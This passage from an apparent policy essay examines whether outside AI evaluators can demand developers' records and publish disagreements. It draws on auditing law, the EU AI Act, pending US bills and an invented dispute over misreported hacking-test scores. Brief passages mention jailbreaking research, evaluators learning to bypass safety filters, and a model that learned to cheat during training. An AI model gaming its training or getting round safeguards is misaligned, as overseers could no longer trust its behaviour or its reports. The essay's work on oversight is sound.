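Withdrawal would make matters worse, because the evaluator would give up any chance of seeing the records later. It is also the hardest step to reverse, because an evaluator can amend a public statement by itself but needs an invitation to return to the developer's offices.

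In principle, the lack of a legal right of access limits a complaint to an authority least, because the evaluator may report a suspicion and the Attorney General can subpoena the scores. In practice, the Attorney General must first decide that the suspicion justifies a subpoena, and an evaluator's memory of a different number is weak grounds for one.

The easiest protection is for both sides to sign a tally at the end of each day's testing and each keep a copy. A tally such as "runs 1 to 40, 12 successes" reveals no trade secrets.

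### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on permission when they talk to a developer's staff. In September 2026, OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The team suspected them of leaking information about the internal designs of OpenAI's models to an outside researcher. OpenAI fired them a week later, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

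Balesni said the investigators had named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, and METR had contracted him to help investigate the Hugging Face attack. On 1 September, The Information had published a story claiming that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. Greenblatt denies that he was the source of any confidential information in the story.

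OpenAI told the Journal that the three had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. Some of them had talked to Greenblatt using disappearing messages on Signal, a messaging app OpenAI had not approved, but the company said this was not the only reason for the firings.

The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company or received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI had named Korbak to the team working with METR, and he talked to Greenblatt on the company's Slack and on Signal. Balesni said he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang, whose case was different, said OpenAI cited repeated access to an executive's email as its reason. She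 said she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can reasonably investigate a leak about its most valuable designs, and disappearing messages make it hard for anyone to prove what they did or did not say. But if the researchers' account of the missing explanation is accurate, their former colleagues have little way of knowing what they may discuss with outsiders. Korbak said that some are now afraid to talk to third parties.

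This matters in a dispute over a safety report because the explanation often comes from an employee. In the invented example, the engineer who changed the eight scores might be willing to explain why. But if she is unsure whether she may discuss it, or on which app, it is sensible for her to say nothing. Evaluators should therefore ask the developer for a written notice to staff listing the evaluators, the approved channels and what is off limits.

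Anthropic has done part of this for METR by telling employees what they may not share. The list includes model architectures, the main subject of the OpenAI leak inquiry. If a new architecture made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, METR might be unable to assess the effect on safety, despite its otherwise generous access.

### What company auditors and inspectors can demand

Under the Companies Act 2006, a British company's auditor has a right of access to the company's books and accounts at all times, and can require directors and employees to provide the information it thinks necessary. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor materially misleading information commits an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. If the auditor still cannot get what it needs, it must say so in its report.

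Under equivalent rules, the evaluator in the example could require the developer to produce the transcripts and the engineer to explain the eight scores. A manager who knew that the scores had been changed but told the evaluator they had not would be committing a crime.

Shareholders can dismiss an auditor early, but the auditor can first send them a written statement of its case. If the company dismisses the auditor over a disagreement about accounting treatment or audit procedure, shareholders can also take the company to court.

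A legal right of access does not guarantee a good audit. Carillion, a British construction company, collapsed in January 2018, less than a year after KPMG had approved its accounts. KPMG had the legal right to the information, and the regulator later fined the firm heavily for failing to challenge what management told it.

Resident inspectors are a closer match for embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each nuclear plant. Federal rules require the operator to give them immediate access equivalent to that of regular plant employees, subject to security and radiation checks. This is roughly the "employee-like" access that AI companies now offer voluntarily.

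The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners permanently on site at the largest American banks, those with more than $500 billion in assets. Examiners can question a national bank's officers under oath. A bank cannot dismiss the examiners, because they work for the government.

But bank examiners generally cannot publish their findings, because examination reports are confidential. An examiner in the 12-in-40 dispute could get the transcripts and press the developer to correct the card, but the public might never learn why the number had changed. A right of access helps an evaluator correct the public record only if the evaluator also has the right to publish its findings.

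### Who gains access under AI law

The European Commission has the strongest power in current AI law. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether it complies when the developer's documents are not enough to tell, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It can fine a developer that refuses.

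Only the Commission can open an evaluation under Article 92, so an outside evaluator would have to persuade it to do so, and the Commission might appoint someone else. The developer could not dismiss the appointed expert, who would work for the Commission under its confidentiality rules. The expert could repeat the network intrusion test but would probably have to leave publication to the Commission.

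The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, covers more routine work. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. They also promise to give the AI Office any available reports by those evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. In the example, the AI Office might then have a report that gives the figure as 12, along with the system card that gives it as four.

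The Code asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels in their paper on model access. At the lowest level, evaluators can only query the model and read its answers. At the next, they also get limited information about its internal workings, and at the highest, they can inspect those workings fully and retrain the model. A developer and an evaluator could disagree in good faith about which level is appropriate, and the Code gives the evaluator no power to settle the disagreement.

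Illinois will go further from 1 January 2028, when SB 315 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the audit, according to MINT Research. The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law, including its requirement to publish a safety framework, but would not necessarily check an individual number in a system card.

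A developer's legal duty to hire an auditor gives the auditor some leverage, because a developer that blocks the audit may break the law by ending the year without one. But the duty does not give the auditor its own right to demand transcripts. The auditor should write that right into its contract, along with the right to object if the developer's summary misdescribes the audit. Otherwise the 12-in-40 problem could happen again in the summary.

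Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt mainly with who may assess AI systems. As first drafted, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. This would have given developers a reason to open their records to a certifier, but it would not have helped an evaluator they had hired for an ordinary test. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and follow rules about their reports, but it focused on auditors' conduct rather than on what developers had to show them.

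The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to have an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. This verifier would have access to unredacted material, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

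A verifier would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. This would give it a strong reason to put its disagreements in writing. If the misreported hacking test hid a serious weakness, a verifier that knew about the 12 and did not challenge the reported four could be risking its own business.

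The bill is not law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). OpenAI has endorsed it. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors.

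It would also let stronger state laws survive, whereas the July version would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By 29 November, Trahan had released a summary but not the full text. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce this one. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for rules on frontier models but describes the scope and timing as uncertain under divided government.

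Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a broader requirement that developers give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The proposal is still a framework rather than a detailed bill, but she may return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee now that her party has won the Senate.

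The White House accord is the weakest option for evaluators. NPR reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised in September to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and a developer could keep its promise by hiring a firm that will quit without saying why in public and let the developer redact anything in its reports.

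| Arrangement | Can the auditor demand evidence? | Can it publish a disagreement? | Can the developer dismiss it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK company auditor | Yes, and misleading it is an offence | Yes, in the audit report | Shareholders can, after it has put its case |
| Expert appointed under Article 92 | Through the Commission | Probably not by itself | No |
| Evaluator under the EU Code | Only what the developer considers appropriate | If its contract allows | Yes |
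| Auditor under Illinois SB 315 | Depends largely on the contract | Depends largely on the contract | Probably, but the developer must have an audit every year |
| Verifier under the FRONTIER Act bill | Yes, at the largest developers | It would report to the Commerce Department | Probably, but only for another licensed verifier |
| Evaluator under the White House accord | No | If its contract allows | Yes |

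### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues have the most developed plan for closing this gap. They want auditors to verify developers' safety claims with deep, secure access to non-public information, including training processes, records of computing use, and interviews with staff. The plan also calls for publishing how much confidence each audit deserves, on a scale of four assurance levels.

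The lowest level, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the best of current practice, relies heavily on what the company provides. An auditor at this level might accept the developer's explanation for the eight changed scores. At the next level, the auditor would have more access and take less on trust, so it would probably ask for the transcripts. At the highest level, it could rule out significant deception, including someone editing the transcripts before handing them over. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

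The scale would be useful even without a new law, because readers could see that a low-level audit had not tested the developer's honesty. Under the proposal, insurers and government buyers would encourage developers to take part. A defence ministry, for example, could refuse to buy a model from a company without a suitable audit. This would put strong pressure on companies that want the contract but very little on others.

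Payment is still a problem. MINT Research reports that Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". The second idea addresses the threat of dismissal, because the developer in the 12-in-40 dispute could not replace its evaluator with a more agreeable one if someone else made the choice.

### Researchers without a contract

Many people who test AI models have no agreement with the developer beyond its terms of service. No confidentiality clause binds them, but the developer can close their accounts.

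Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a study of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Their terms often prohibited methods that safety researchers use, such as jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). A researcher who jailbroke a model to show that its safeguards were weak could face a ban or legal action.

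The study proposes a safe harbour for these researchers too, which would protect them from account suspensions as well as lawsuits. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. The EU Code has since adopted a similar protection for some evaluators of released models. Signatories promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing models or publishing results, if the evaluators follow conditions such as leaving users' private data alone.

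Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbours, but want them to protect only those who follow good practice and to leave no gap in liability. This seems sensible, since a hacker could easily claim to be doing research.

A safe harbour protects the access a researcher already has but does not add to it. In the invented example, an independent researcher could repeat the network intrusion test on the released model, which may refuse many hacking requests that the evaluator's version accepted. If she got four successes in 40, matching the developer's count, the refusals could explain the low number, so her result would not show which count of the original runs was correct. If she got 12 despite the refusals, that would be much stronger evidence that the card understated the risk.

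### The case against mandatory access

Security is the most serious objection to a legal right of access. An evaluator who can study a model's safety filters also learns how to get round them. Charnock and colleagues explain that even the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can reveal details of its architecture. An evaluator who works at several companies may also unintentionally carry ideas between them. If the law gave many organisations a right of access, the one with the worst security could become the easiest way to steal a model.

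Much of this risk is manageable. Evaluators can work on the developer's own computers in a supervised room and agree not to join a competitor for a period after the evaluation. Certain senior bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strict enough rules, evaluators could in some ways pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be able to leave for a rival at once.

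Some tests can also keep the developer's model and the evaluator's questions secret. In a pilot published in August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents the operator cannot read. Google and the institute first approved the code that would run there, then the model and the encrypted test questions were loaded. Only the institute could decrypt and grade the answers. MINT Research reports that the computing overhead was below 5%, but that some of Google's code remained closed to inspection and Google's own services helped to verify the enclave.

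If both sides had also agreed to put the scoring code in the enclave, the 12-in-40 dispute might never have started, because neither side could have changed the scores afterwards. But an evaluator cannot learn from an enclave how a company's staff use a model or whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. Hosting evaluators takes engineers and lawyers away from other work, which is a small expense for a company with billions of dollars in revenue but could be a serious burden for a small one. A paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that audit rules could become "regulatory moats" that protect the largest firms, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The revenue thresholds in SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act partly address this concern.

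The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo planned to send six to OpenAI. If each of the six companies in the White House accord hosted one team of that size all year, they would need 36 specialists. Rotating the teams to keep them from becoming too friendly with their hosts would take perhaps twice as many. They would have to come from a field of a few dozen organisations that also test new models before release. If a law required full access everywhere next year, developers might hire auditors who knew little about AI, so the delay until 2028 in Illinois has some merit.

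Voluntary access can also disadvantage a developer that lets evaluators in, because they may publish its failures while a rival that keeps them out looks better. A legal duty to grant access would put both developers in the same position.

A right of access may also achieve little on its own. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology has said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." A right to see the transcripts would let evaluators prove that the number was 12, but someone would still have to make the developer correct the card.

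Lawmakers could start with a much narrower right that would cover this kind of dispute:

A developer that publishes a statement about an outside evaluator's work must, on request, give the evaluator the records the statement is based on. The evaluator may publish a correction if the records show that the statement is false. The developer may redact security-sensitive details but not the result.

In the example, the developer would have to hand over 40 transcripts from a test the evaluator had designed. That would add little security risk and perhaps a day's work, and it would not require new evaluators. This limited right would not help METR investigate how a model learned to cheat during training, because the developer may have published nothing about METR's work on that subject. Lawmakers would have to create a much broader right for that, and they would have to deal with the security and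 staffing problems first.
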